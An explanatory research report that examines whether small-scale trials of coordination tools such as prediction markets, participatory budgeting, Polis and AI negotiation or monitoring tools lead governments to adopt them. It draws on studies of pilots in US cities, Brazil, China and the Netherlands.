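# Do small-scale trials of coordination tools lead to government adoption?

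## The five tools and the argument for proving them small first

A coordination tool is a procedure or piece of software that helps many people pool information, find agreement or share out resources. Examples include participatory budgeting and prediction markets. Some researchers who study advanced AI want governments to use AI-enabled tools of this kind soon, because they expect AI to bring harder decisions and leave less time for each. Several of them suggest proving the tools first where little is at stake, then using the results to persuade larger institutions. Five older tools have histories long enough to check whether governments respond to trials in this way.

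### The five tools

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, so the price works as a running forecast. Economists at the University of Iowa opened the first modern one in 1988, on that year's US presidential election.

In participatory budgeting, residents help decide how a city spends part of its budget by proposing projects and voting on them. Porto Alegre, Brazil, began it in 1989, after the Workers' Party won the mayor's office.

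Polis is software for very large discussions. People write short statements and vote on one another's, and the program looks for statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree. Its first prominent government use was in Taiwan in 2015, when volunteers and officials together ran an online consultation about Uber.

Quadratic funding divides a pot of matching money among projects, rewarding the number of donors more than the size of their gifts. A project that receives one dollar from each of a hundred donors gets far more from the pot than one that receives a hundred dollars from a single donor. Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software, ran the first rounds in 2019.

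Crowdsourced fact-checking lets users of a social media platform attach corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. Twitter started the best-known system, now called Community Notes, in 2021 under the name Birdwatch.

This report uses "coordination tool" more broadly than some of the literature does. Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (80,000 Hours, 2025) separates epistemic tools, which help people work out what is true or likely, from coordination tools, which help groups with competing interests decide together. Prediction markets and fact-checking are epistemic tools under that division. This report uses one term for both kinds because the question of how a public body comes to use them is much the same.

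### Why some researchers want AI versions early

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters often date it by a narrower event, the arrival of AI that can replace the best human AI researchers.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the fullest case for having coordination tools before then in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). The paper starts from the view that rapid AI progress is now the greatest source of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Part of the danger is a failure to coordinate. AI companies and countries might all prefer that everyone go slowly, but still race because they cannot count on each other to slow down. Tools that find deals the parties can accept, or check whether the parties keep them, could make a slower pace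 possible.

Commercial developers will probably build many such tools anyway, so the case for extra effort depends on timing. Forethought suggests that extra effort might bring commercially obvious applications forward by a few weeks or months and neglected ones by many months or even years, but doubts that it could bring any important application forward by decades. When AI is improving quickly, though, a few months can change the order in which technologies arrive. Qureshi gives the example of verification tools that arrive just early enough for companies or states to agree on safety commitments before anyone builds a dangerous system. Tools that arrive after AI has matched human abilities in every domain may be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

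Building helpful tools is also attractive because a small group can do it without asking anyone, whereas holding back a dangerous technology usually takes agreement among many parties. Getting a government to use the tool still takes at least that government's consent. People disagree about how many should work on this. Forethought suggests around 30% of everyone in the existential risk field, while Qureshi calls the area immature and would like a few hundred people in it.

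Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from April 2026, describes what the tools might look like. Three of its designs matter most for governments.

*Fast facilitation* is a mediator for groups of 3 to 300 people. The system interviews each person briefly and in private, maps where people agree and differ, and sends the group a summary and a proposed next step. People approve or complain, and the system revises. It goes through more rounds for more important decisions.

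*Automated negotiation* gives each party an AI delegate, which learns what the party wants by reading documents and asking questions. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator that can hear private information from one side without passing it to the other. The mediator searches for deals all sides would like, and each delegate brings a proposal back for a human decision. Forethought concedes that, because of impossibility theorems, no such system can remove every incentive to mislead the mediator. The aim is to make lying rarely worthwhile or hard to do well.

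*Confidential monitoring* is for agreements that fail because nobody can check them. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and fix the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of the first organisation's data, then tells both sides its conclusions and whether its access was good enough. The data is then removed from the auditor's servers. Forethought considers this technically the hardest of the three because the valuable uses, such as checking international agreements, require very high reliability.

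Several of these ideas resemble the older tools. Fast facilitation does a similar job to Polis, and Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes an AI version of community notes that would cover all kinds of content, as well as forecasts that anyone could look up as they would search the web. Forethought also warns that better coordination helps cartels and coup plotters as well as citizens, so it favours choosing carefully among designs over speeding up everything.

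### How the tools would reach governments

Forethought expects businesses to adopt most of this technology because cheaper negotiation and arbitration save money. Governments have less of that incentive. Some of the tools may also be expensive to run, in which case wealthy private actors would by default gain the most from them, while coordination across whole societies would fall behind. Confidential monitoring faces a further obstacle because it needs large investments up front and its benefits are spread over many people who will not pay for it.

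*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) attributes the US federal government's lag to scarce technical staff, slow procurement, old computer systems, and the personal risk officials take, for little reward, when they try something new. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. Adoption has since picked up, though Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found use still concentrated in a handful of large agencies. Vaintrob worries that an agency that hasn't learned to use AI before a crisis may rush to install powerful systems during one, with no time to test them.

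To close the gap, Forethought proposes building trust and legitimacy by starting soon, developing the tools in the open, and paying for evaluations that show how well they perform. It would start with low-stakes uses. For example, an office could let AI delegates negotiate the thermostat setting. Forethought calls such applications "a great training ground" for more serious systems. Its design for arbitration is more cautious. An AI system receives all the evidence in a real dispute and reaches its own verdict, but human arbitrators make the actual decision, and anyone can then compare the two.

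The proposal most closely tied to government is software that compares a public institution's statements with its internal records. Full deployment would probably need new laws, and the institutions under scrutiny may resist, so Forethought would begin with voluntary pilots at oversight bodies that already have the right to see the data and want better tools. It suggests working with an inspector general, an official who investigates a US agency from within, on software that checks whether the agency had good grounds for withholding documents from the public. Successful pilots would provide evidence that would help build political support for going further.

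Other Forethought writing puts more weight on a tool's track record. *Design sketches* (2026) says that trust in tools for strategic awareness should ideally rest on documented results that an outsider can check, although many other things affect trust. It adds that a tool has to serve the interests of a particular person or group inside the organisation, who will have to stake their reputation on it. *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) predicts that as AI takes over more of software development, the hard part will become getting people to trust the right tools. It expects this to be easier for forecasting systems than for most tools, because it is simple to check whether the events they forecast happened. The paper also warns that early trust could go to a mediocre product and keep better ones out.

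The plainest statement of the small-first strategy came earlier, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024). In it, Lukas Finnveden expected enough friction in working with governments that it would be better to improve AI forecasting outside them and offer it to them once it was good. He called this a weakly held guess and said he would welcome an attempt by anyone who knew governments better and saw a way to work with them. He also noted that human forecasting tournaments and similar methods have never really caught on, which might mean nobody will want AI forecasting either. But he argued that a field used to scoring AI systems numerically needs less cultural change, and that AI forecasters will eventually be good enough to create strong incentives to use them.

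### Hanson's case for field trials

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for trials of new institutions since well before language models. His favourite is the decision market, a prediction market that estimates the consequences of each option a decision-maker is considering. In *Best Cause* (2019) he set out why such ideas stall. Someone has to notice a problem, someone has to invent a solution, people have to test it, and the versions that work have to spread to new places, usually after a good deal of adjustment. Academics are rewarded for the early stages. They can publish theorems about a new institution, laboratory experiments on it and sometimes a simple field experiment, but then, in Hanson's phrase, they "drop the innovation ball", because they gain nothing further from fitting the idea to a messy organisation. Businesses will take the last, cheap steps if they can own the result,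 but almost nobody pays for the work in between.

Hanson thinks money is less scarce than organisations willing to put up with disruption while somebody tries one variant after another. In another essay, *Needed*, he adds that organisations that do host trials mostly want to be associated with prestigious academics and have little interest in adopting what they test. He still recommends starting with small-scale versions wherever an idea allows it. In *My Best Idea* (April 2026), he reported that some trials of decision markets had begun in the last few years, and that organisations, whose decisions are usually political, had long been unwilling to run them.

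Hanson wants trials mainly to find out which details make an institution work, since nobody knows until people have tried several. Forethought wants them for that reason too, but also as a demonstration to people who were not there. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI for societal uplift as a path to victory* combined the two reasons, suggesting "road-testing weaker versions to smooth the way for adoption". A trial can achieve the first aim and fail at the second, for instance if its organisers learn a great deal but no official ever hears of it.

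### The argument in six premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, and Forethought recommends other things besides trials. But their suggestions add up to a position that is worth stating in full. The track-record-first argument is the claim that proving a tool in small settings is the best way to get it into serious institutions in time. It needs six premises:

1. A small trial can show that the tool works where a government would use it.
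2. The officials who matter learn of the result and believe it.
3. Believing it leads them to adopt the tool.
4. Adoption gives the tool weight in decisions, and it lasts.
5. All this happens before transformative AI.
6. No other use of the same effort does better.

The argument needs premises 1 to 5 all to hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 60% each, it is about 8%. Even an 8% chance can justify a cheap attempt at something very valuable, so low odds alone don't defeat the argument. The odds still matter because premise 6 compares the trial route with whatever else the same people and money could do.

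Premise 1 generalizes from the setting of the trial to the setting of use. Colleagues who let software settle the office temperature have little reason to lie to it, but an institution under investigation may have strong reasons to. Forethought says that the technical bar is substantially higher when an institution manipulates the data it hands over.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. An official might accept that a forecasting tool is accurate and still see nothing to gain from using it. Forethought's remark about needing an insider who will stake their reputation on the tool concerns premise 3, and better evidence of accuracy would not necessarily persuade anyone to do that.

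Premise 4 can fail in two ways. A city might run an online consultation every year and never change a decision because of it, or it might follow the results until a new mayor closes the programme. Premise 5 sets a deadline for the whole sequence, and forecasters disagree about when it falls. For premise 6, the competing approaches include persuading a legislature to require the tool, hiring technical staff into agencies, and Vaintrob's proposal for teams of AI experts who stand ready to join the government in an emergency.

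The next section defines trial, track record and adoption, which premises 1 and 4 depend on. "Do governments act on the results of trials?" covers research on government trials in general, which bears on premises 2 and 3. The five sections on individual tools test premises 1 to 4 against what happened to each tool, and the section on AI-enabled tools does the same for newer systems. "Other routes into government" covers premise 6, and "Is there enough time before transformative AI?" covers premise 5.

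## What counts as a trial, a track record and an adoption

### Trials and their lookalikes

A small-scale trial is a test of whether a tool works, limited in time, place or stakes. Governments usually call this a pilot. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) describes a pilot as a small, usually short trial of a new approach that helps officials decide whether to put more money into it. *Trying It Out* (Jowell 2003), a review of British pilots for the Cabinet Office, sets the stricter condition that the policy must still be open to change when the results come in. A project isn't a trial if officials would go ahead with the policy even after bad results.

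Many official pilots fail this check. Civil servants and ministers told Jowell about "pilots" of policies that were already fixed, and about genuine trials with names like "trailblazer" and "pathfinder". Officials had given one minister a list of such labels to choose from. Governments also sometimes start a pilot to put off a decision, hoping the problem will go away.

In a demonstration, organisers who already believe in a tool show other people how to use it. *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) compares this to an expert chef's cooking demonstration. The organisers pick the most capable sites, which makes sense for teaching but reveals little about how an ordinary office would cope.

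In one of the English programmes in that study, the Whole System Demonstrators, testing a tool clashed with promoting it. Evaluators ran a randomised trial of equipment for monitoring patients at home, with over 6,000 participants. Some local managers had signed up expecting to show off services they already ran, but the trial's rules kept them from enrolling their existing users. While the trial was still testing whether the equipment worked, the Department of Health paid for a network that encouraged other health organisations to consider buying it.

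A publicity exercise can succeed without producing any findings. *Judging success in policy pilots* (Australia and New Zealand School of Government, 2022) recommends a framework that separates the success of a policy process, of the programme itself and of its politics. A minister who launches a consultation app, gets good press and never looks at the answers has a political success, but nobody has learned whether the app works.

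The first year of a permanent programme is the hardest case to distinguish from a trial, because a trial can become permanent halfway through. In 2006, thirteen English councils began testing individual budgets, which let people who needed social care buy their own services. Evaluators randomly assigned people to receive either a budget or the usual services. Less than a year into the trial, a new minister announced that individual budgets would soon be national policy. Councils then had to prepare to offer budgets to everyone while explaining to the control group why they still couldn't have one. A list of pilots that led to national policies would include this one, although the decision came before the evaluators had reported their findings.

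### Track records

A track record is a set of documented results from past uses that an outsider can check. A vendor's page of success stories does not qualify, because the outsider also needs to know which uses went badly. Information about failures can be hard to get. Spada and Ryan's *The failure to examine failures in democratic innovation* describes small organisations that run public consultations, depend on their reputation to survive, and increasingly require academics who join their research boards to sign confidentiality agreements.

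It also matters what a track record measures. For a prediction market, a record of accuracy compares prices with what happened, for example by checking whether about 70% of the events the market put at 70% occurred. For a consultation tool, organisers more often have a record of satisfaction, such as a survey in which participants call the process fair. A record of better decisions is much harder to build, because it requires comparing what officials decided with what they would have decided without the tool, and then showing that the change was an improvement.

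Accurate forecasts do not guarantee better decisions. Suppose a market gives a 90% chance that a ministry's new computer system will be late, and it is late. Officials may have expected the delay already, or signed a contract they couldn't leave. Satisfaction among staff and participants is even weaker evidence that a tool improves decisions. The Australian Treasury's guide treats a pilot's acceptability to these groups as part of its feasibility, separate from how its results compare with usual practice. According to Spada and Ryan, most evaluations of public deliberation report that participants learned something and felt more able to take part in politics, but very few examine effects on policy. A tool can therefore receive many favourable evaluations without anyone having tested whether it improves a government's decisions.

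### Five levels of adoption

Adoption is the use of a tool by a public body as part of its work. It comes in five levels:

1. **One-off use.** The body uses the tool once, for a single question or event.
2. **Repeated use at an official's discretion.** The body uses the tool again because somebody there wants to, and can stop whenever that person leaves or loses interest. This usually takes a sponsor, meaning a senior official or politician who wants the tool and can give it money, staff or authority.
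3. **A standing programme.** The tool has a budget, staff and an institutional owner, the office whose job it is to run the tool once the trial ends.
4. **A duty to respond.** Each time the tool produces results, the body must say publicly what it will do about them and why.
5. **Binding results.** The body has to carry out what the tool's users decide.

The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community is at level 4. It has a permanent citizens' assembly, and politicians must justify rejecting any of the assembly's recommendations. Participatory budgeting reaches level 5 where the city must fund the projects that win the vote.

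A mandate is a law or binding rule that requires a public body to use a tool or respond to its results. A law that only requires use can keep a tool running for decades even if its results don't influence decisions.

An exercise can also have weight without being permanent. Mattes and Massie (2024) measure the two separately in *Failure to Launch*, a study of new forms of public participation in Canada. They call an exercise influential if it makes a decision or the authorities guarantee a response, and they record whether it happened once, recurs on a schedule or stands permanently. British Columbia's citizens' assembly on electoral reform, which began work in the early 2000s, was influential because its recommendation was certain to go to a referendum, but the province convened the assembly only once. It stays at level 1 on the five-level scale because levels 4 and 5 require an obligation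 that applies every time. A single event like this does not meet premise 4 of the track-record-first argument, which requires lasting weight.

If officials use the output of a trial inside government in a real decision, the scale counts the trial as a one-off use. That use can't also count as adoption resulting from the trial, because then every trial hosted by a government would support the claim that trials lead to adoption. The trial counts as having led to adoption only if the government body uses the tool again.

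### Hard cases

*A consultation's result matches a law already drafted.* This is level 1 because the government has used the tool once, but the match is poor evidence that the consultation influenced the law. In *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, Vrydagh (2022) studied a panel of 40 Brussels residents who produced 74 ideas for the region's transport plan in 2017. The final plan matched 55 of the ideas (74%), but 44 of the 74 already fitted what the governing politicians had said they wanted. The first version of the plan fully took up 25 of those 44, compared with 7 of the 30 that were new to the politicians' agenda. Officials told Vrydagh that they had learned no new ideas from the panel.

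They also told him that the panel had mattered a great deal. Motorists' groups were loud, the transport administration was unpopular, and the panel let officials say that ordinary residents supported the plan. So the panel may have helped the plan survive while adding little to its text. A mismatch can also mislead. The residents wanted a toll for drivers from outside Brussels, but officials said European law would not allow it. The plan instead proposed a charge per kilometre for everyone.

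A better test is whether the decision would have happened without the consultation. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* applies that test to Berlin's citizens' assembly on climate and finds that only a small share of its proposals influenced policy. The test also matters for vTaiwan, the Taiwanese project that used Polis in its consultation on Uber. The often-repeated figure for the share of its consultations that led to government action may include decisions that would have happened anyway.

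*A ministry buys the software and never uses it.* This is not adoption at any level, though the vendor would list the ministry as a client. The software may not be at fault. ACT-IAC's *Pilots to Production* (2026), from a US association of government and industry technologists, attributes many failed pilots to weak governance, security problems and a lack of commitment rather than technical faults. If three analysts in the ministry start using the software every week because they like it, the ministry is at level 2.

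*A government meets a legal duty only formally.* A law might require a city to answer every result, and the city might send the same two lines of thanks each time. The programme then belongs at level 3 if it has its own budget and staff, and at level 2 or lower if it doesn't. Mattes and Massie likewise recorded what governments were doing rather than what legislation required. Vancouver gave a substantive response after a citizens' assembly on one neighbourhood's plan. The city went through the recommendations line by line, noted which it had included, changed or rejected, and gave reasons for the changes and rejections.

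A programme that ran for years and then closed counts as adopted only for the years it was running. Any claim about adoption therefore needs a date and a duration. This is especially important for participatory budgeting in Brazil, where only about half the programmes last four years.

### Why counts of adoption mislead

A count gives equal weight to cases of very different value. Mattes and Massie began with 171 cases of democratic innovation in Canada from 2000 to 2020. They removed those with no link to government policy or too little evidence to classify, which left 106. Of these, 90.6% happened only once. Six were both influential and recurring, and the only permanent one was an Indigenous nation's self-government, which is not really a consultation tool. One could accurately report 171 cases, 106, or only the seven that had both influence and some permanence.

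Another problem is that people mostly hear about successes. Porto Alegre's budget and Taiwan's Uber consultation are well known because they went unusually well. Academic research has the same bias. Spada and Ryan reviewed a decade of articles in seven political science journals and found 151 empirical studies of deliberation. Of these, 64% presented best practices, and only seven examined cases that the researchers themselves considered failures. None of the seven appeared in the five leading journals. A reader who relied on those journals would badly overestimate how often these tools work.

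Evidence from failed pilots also disappears inside government. Ettelt (2014) observed in *Let's be honest that pilots are not just about testing* that officials want proof of success and are "distinctly uncomfortable" with findings that might embarrass them. Jowell had recommended a central electronic store of pilot reports, good and bad, and thought a pilot that exposed a flawed policy should count as a success.

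Even a complete record invites a mistake about percentages. Take an invented case. Two hundred governments each run a successful trial of some tool, and 10 of them go on to adopt it. Across the world 40 governments adopt the tool, so the other 30 did so without a successful trial of their own. Two shares follow:

- Of the successful trials, 10 out of 200 led on to adoption, which is 5%.
- Of the adoptions, 10 out of 40 followed a successful trial, which is 25%.

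Anyone deciding whether to fund another trial needs to know the share of trials that led to adoption (5%). But people who study adoption usually start from the governments that adopted, so they find the share of adopters that had run a successful trial first (25%). These two shares can be much further apart. If all 40 adopters (100%) had run a successful trial first, only 20% of trials would have led to adoption.

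Missing records distort the figures further. Suppose that 150 of the 190 trials that did not lead to adoption left no public record. A researcher would then find 50 successful trials, 10 of which led to adoption, and report an adoption rate of 20% when the true rate is 5%.

### What would show that trials cause adoption

To tell whether the trials made any difference, we need to compare the 5% with the adoption rate among governments that had no successful trial. If there were 600 of these governments, their 30 adoptions also come to 5%, and the trials apparently achieved nothing. If there were 3,000, their rate is 1%, and governments with a successful trial were five times as likely to adopt.

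Even a fivefold gap in adoption could have a cause other than the trial. A city that volunteers for a trial probably has a mayor who already likes the tool and might have adopted it anyway. A fairer comparison would match trial cities with others of similar size, money and politics, and follow both groups for several years. If more cities apply than the organisers can take, choosing among them by lot would be better still. The cities that lose the draw wanted the trial as much as those that win, so a later difference in adoption is much easier to credit to the trial.

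A lottery of this kind measures how hosting a trial affects the host, whose staff learn the tool and may come to depend on it. But the track-record-first argument depends mostly on officials who were not there hearing about the results and acting on them. To test that, researchers have to vary which officials hear about the results.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether telling mayors about trial results leads their towns to adopt the policy. At a convention in Brasília, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Keen mayors were more likely to attend, so the researchers compared everyone invited with everyone not invited. Some 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the uninvited mayors'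 towns were using such letters. Being invited had raised the chance of using them by about 4 percentage points on average, and attending had raised it by 10.

The evidence about letters seems to have caused at least part of the increase, because the researchers found no increase in another common method, financial rewards for paying. If the session had only reminded mayors that they wanted more tax revenue, the use of rewards would probably have risen too. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, about a third of the towns already sent them, and they bring in money. A tool that lets residents overrule the mayor has none of these advantages, so its supporters should probably expect an increase of less than 10 points from a similar session.

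Without a randomised study, dated documents can still help show whether a trial led to adoption. Scotland tested court orders that sent drug-using offenders to treatment, the interim results were encouraging, and a national roll-out began in 2001. By then England and Wales had already rolled the orders out, and Jowell's review records that this, along with pressure in the Scottish Parliament, influenced the decision to begin early. Minutes or drafts from before and after the interim results might show how much the trial contributed to that decision, which the order of events alone cannot show.

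## Do governments act on the results of trials?

Premises 2 and 3 of the track-record-first argument are that officials learn of a trial's results, believe them, and then adopt what the trial tested. Most research on these steps concerns ordinary government business such as reminder letters, preschool programmes and farm insurance. Governments run enough trials in these areas for researchers to count how many led to adoption, which gives a baseline for coordination tools.

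### What US cities did after 73 trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 67 departments in 30 US cities that had together run 73 randomised trials with the Britain-based Behavioural Insights Team from 2015 to 2019. The team and city employees revised a letter, email or text message, sent the new versions to residents chosen at random, and measured what share did what the city wanted, such as paying an overdue bill or turning up for a police entrance exam. On average, the new versions raised that share from about 15% to 17%.

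The results should have been easy to adopt. The messages cost little, the city's lawyers and communications staff had dealt with most objections beforehand, and the team tested only changes that the city could realistically keep. Afterwards the team gave the city's leaders a short report and a presentation. In 15 cases a city employee still remembered the result years later, correctly in 14 of them. Premise 2 therefore seems to have held in most of these cities, so the study mainly tests premise 3.

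Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking every department which messages it was sending. They counted a trial as adopted if the city had ever used one of the tested messages afterwards, even if it had since stopped. By that generous standard, cities adopted 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The Behavioural Insights Team had abandoned another 27 trials partway through because of logistical or bureaucratic obstacles. If none of those led to further use, only about one in five of all the trials did.

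The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted messages from 30% of the trials that found a statistically significant benefit (one unlikely to be due to chance), 25% of those with a positive but uncertain result, and 25% of those that found no benefit or a harmful effect. Some officials may have liked the new wording whatever the trial found, for instance because it was clearer.

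| Trials compared | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Smallest third of effects / largest third | 17% / 38% |
| Smaller cities / larger cities | 22% / 32% |
| Original city staff had left / someone had stayed | 19% / 33% |
| Message was new to the city / city already sent it | 12% / 67% |

With only 73 trials, chance could explain every gap in the table except the last. In 21 trials, the city changed a message it already sent, and it kept a new version after 14 of them. In the other 52, the message was new, and the city kept it after only six. Cities dropped two new messages that had moved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

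Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 people, most of them academics but some from nudge units and governments, to predict the results. On average, they expected existing messages to have an 11-point advantage, far below the actual 55 points. Government workers came closest, with a guess of 22 points.

DellaVigna and colleagues explain the gap by separating a city's decision to send a message from its later decision about the wording. Sending a message takes staff, a schedule and usually some money. Changing the text is simple if a reminder already goes out every year, but if the message existed only for the trial, somebody has to set up a new routine, and usually nobody does. Whenever a city failed to adopt a new message, it was because it sent nothing.

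DellaVigna and colleagues found that the gap was about the same for emails and texts, so printing costs can't explain it. It also persisted between trials in the same city, so it can't be explained by some cities being better run. Trials weren't randomly assigned to new or existing messages, so some unmeasured difference could still contribute. But they point to a similar pattern in foreign aid. In an earlier study of innovations funded by the US aid agency, those that used existing distribution networks were three times as likely to reach wide use, although they may also have been cheaper.

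The researchers then asked city employees why 25 promising trials had not led to adoption, and asked 45 officials from other cities the same questions. Both groups said that it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority. One official explained that evaluation was extra work on top of people's regular jobs, so unless a manager expects it, "it falls off their priority list". Both groups ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders last, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to win governments over with a better track record.

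### When evidence does change decisions

The same 73 trials also provide the best evidence that governments do act on results. Among the 21 trials of existing messages, cities adopted nine of the ten messages that had a statistically significant benefit and five of the other eleven. These numbers are small, but the pattern is what we would expect if officials use evidence when it is easy to act on. In five of the six cases where a city adopted one of several new versions compared in a trial, it chose the most effective one.

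The pattern was reversed for new messages. The published percentages imply that cities kept only one of the 23 new messages that had a statistically significant benefit, and five of the 29 that did not. This difference may be due to chance. Still, the track-record-first argument relies on successful trials of new things leading to adoption, and here they almost never did.

Indirect influence was almost as common as direct adoption. After 22% of the trials, city staff reported using similar wording elsewhere or later running trials of their own. They reported this more often when the result was statistically significant. A count of direct adoptions misses these effects, but they are harder to verify because the evidence depends on what staff chose to mention.

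The Brazilian research gives more reason for optimism. Hjort and colleagues, whose session on tax reminders made towns more likely to send them, also ran a separate experiment on the beliefs of 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors. Each official received 100 lottery tickets for a free trip to the United States and could give some up to learn what a study had found about early childhood programmes. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99% offered at least one. The researchers supplied the tickets, so this is better evidence of curiosity than of willingness to spend public money.

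On average, officials who saw a result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it, though around a quarter didn't change theirs at all. The researchers found no general tendency to favour good news or to dismiss findings that contradicted officials' existing views. Officials also gave studies from the United States as much weight as studies from Colombia and Jamaica, which suggests that a track record built in one country could persuade people in another.

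Officials trusted larger studies more, but by much less than the difference in size justified. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, so under standard statistical assumptions, officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their prior opinions. They gave it 1.8 times as much. Officials might therefore find a thousand scored forecasts from a forecasting tool only slightly more convincing than a hundred.

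The tax experiment shows that information can also spread within a government. More than a year after the session, mayors who had attended gave more accurate estimates of how well reminder letters work, and so did the tax officials in their towns, most of whom had not attended. This is encouraging for premise 2, because the person who hears about a tool will often not be the one who runs it.

The effect on policy is less certain. The 10-point rise in towns whose mayors attended is only a best estimate, and the data are compatible with anything from about zero to 20 points. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a simple recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked as well. A municipal association that mayors trusted also backed the session. The researchers don't know why officials, if they value this kind of information, don't already seek it out.

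Existing routines may have mattered in Brazil too. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data, they estimated that the session persuaded about 42% of the towns already sending a letter, and about 3% of other towns, to adopt the recommended wording. The first figure is imprecise, and a different model fits the data just as well. But in the experiment with lottery tickets, officials whose towns already ran an early childhood programme offered the most for research on such programmes.

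Officials can learn from trials, and usually do when someone they trust brings them the result. They can act on it much more easily if they were already doing something similar.

### China's policy experiments

Governments can also be too ready to act on a trial. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses almost 20,000 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments that Chinese ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. In these experiments, the central government tries a policy in a few places, often in several waves, before deciding whether to extend it nationwide.

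About 54% of these experiments became national policy, twice the adoption rate in the US cities. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the Chinese data leave out local trials that never received central approval and so cover only ideas that ministers already thought promising. About 31% of the experiments also had a timetable for national roll-out before they started, which makes them look more like the first stage of a settled policy than a trial.

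Outcomes varied widely. Carbon trading began in five cities and two provinces in 2011 and went national in 2021. Starting in 2017, insurance against agricultural catastrophes reached 14 provinces and then stopped. A county finance reform spread to 1,246 counties over more than a decade, but the government ended the experiment in 2015 without extending it to the rest.

China's national planning commission says test sites should be balanced and fairly representative. Yet in more than 80% of the experiments, the sites were richer, on average, than the places left out. Politics seems to explain nearly half of this bias toward richer places. Local leaders with better prospects of promotion took part in more experiments. The number of experiments a ministry ran in a province rose by about 29% when its new minister had previously worked there. Places with recent unrest were less likely to take part.

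Local leaders had good reason to make trials succeed. Those who took part in a successful trial were 22% more likely to be promoted, while those whose trial failed had no such advantage. Local governments spent about 5% more on the relevant policy area during trials. Other places did not raise spending similarly when the policy went national, so the trial results overstated the policy's likely effect in most of the country.

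The central government did not fully correct for any of this. It was more likely to extend a policy if it had tried it in richer places, or if the test sites happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the trial, although the windfall had nothing to do with whether the policy worked. After the national roll-out, places that resembled the test sites benefited more than the rest. The journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), reaches the same conclusion about how the government interprets its experiments.

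The evidence from China supports premise 3 but casts doubt on premise 1. Officials acted on trial results, but those results were partly due to wealth and effort that other places could not match. Trials of coordination tools could have the same problem. A mayor who hopes to build a career on an online consultation will probably give it the best facilitators and read the results personally. Another city that buys the same software because of that trial could get much less from it.

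The central government's enthusiasm also matters. New experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and fell to about half that by 2020. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traces the spread of local policies through millions of documents and finds that individual officials drive much of the innovation. Since 2013, tighter central control has led to less local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

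### The pilot paradox and the politics of scaling up

Dutch researchers looked for a different obstacle in six climate adaptation pilots in the Netherlands. Such pilots usually run at the edge of the normal policy system or outside it, where people have room to try unusual ideas. The *pilot paradox* is that the conditions that help a pilot succeed as an experiment can also keep its results out of policy.

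The Spatial Adaptation Knowledge Portal's *Spatial Adaptation Living Lab in Dordrecht* distinguishes between internal and external success. A pilot succeeds internally if its organisers carry it out well and learn from it, and externally if the outcome feeds into new projects and policies and so brings lasting change. Jitske van Popering, one of the researchers behind the idea, told the portal that the two require opposite conditions: creative people and some distance from existing policy to invent something, then people who persevere and close ties to the departments that will have to work with it to make it permanent.

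Suppose a city's innovation team tests consultation software by asking residents about the future of an empty building. The vendor lends the software for free, so there is no procurement process. The team chooses the question and doesn't need the planning department's approval. It can start within weeks and learn a good deal about the software. But when the trial ends, the planning department has no contract, no trained staff and no pending decision that depends on the result. The 52 new messages in the US cities were in a similar position.

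The Dutch evidence consists of case studies, so it can't show how often governments act on the results of trials. *Pilots en hun doorwerking* (van Popering-Verkerk, Vreugdenhil and colleagues, 2020) examines four pilots in the city of Dordrecht that were meant both to show that an idea was feasible and to bring about lasting change. *Conditions for upscaling climate adaptation measures* (2025) notes that few freshwater pilots have grown beyond the trial stage and examines one exception, the BodemUP project.

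If the paradox is real, it is a particular problem for trials that start where little is at stake. An office can let AI delegates negotiate the thermostat setting without much argument because nobody important cares about the outcome, but this also means that nobody important is interested in the trial's results. Forethought's proposal to work with inspectors general partly avoids this problem because the software would support work that those offices already do.

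Politics can also affect whether officials consider a pilot successful. In *The Politics of Experimental Policymaking*, Harbuzova (2026) compares job-creation pilots for unemployed people in France, Austria and Greece. She finds that officials called a pilot a success and expanded it only if it fit the ideology of politicians at several levels of government and did not harm their political position. This complicates premise 2, because two politicians could read the same evaluation and disagree about whether the pilot had worked if one of them does not think the state should create jobs.

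Harbuzova also draws on research in Estonia and Finland about why politicians agree to experiments. They weigh the credit they might receive against the blame, and consider when the results will arrive. A trial of a far-reaching policy usually needs more time and a larger scale than a trial of a minor one. It may still be running when the politician who approved it leaves office, so a successor would get the credit. The research covers only three pilots in two countries, so it can show how these motives work but not how many good pilots they stop.

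### From letters to tools that shift influence

Rewording a bill doesn't change anyone's powers, whereas participatory budgeting gives residents control over money that the council used to allocate. A public forecast can embarrass a minister by showing that a favourite project will probably be late. Officials may resist such a tool because they believe it works. In the US trials, the Behavioural Insights Team cleared the political and legal obstacles before it tested anything. With a coordination tool, the worst obstacles may appear only after the trial, when someone proposes using the tool's results to make real decisions.

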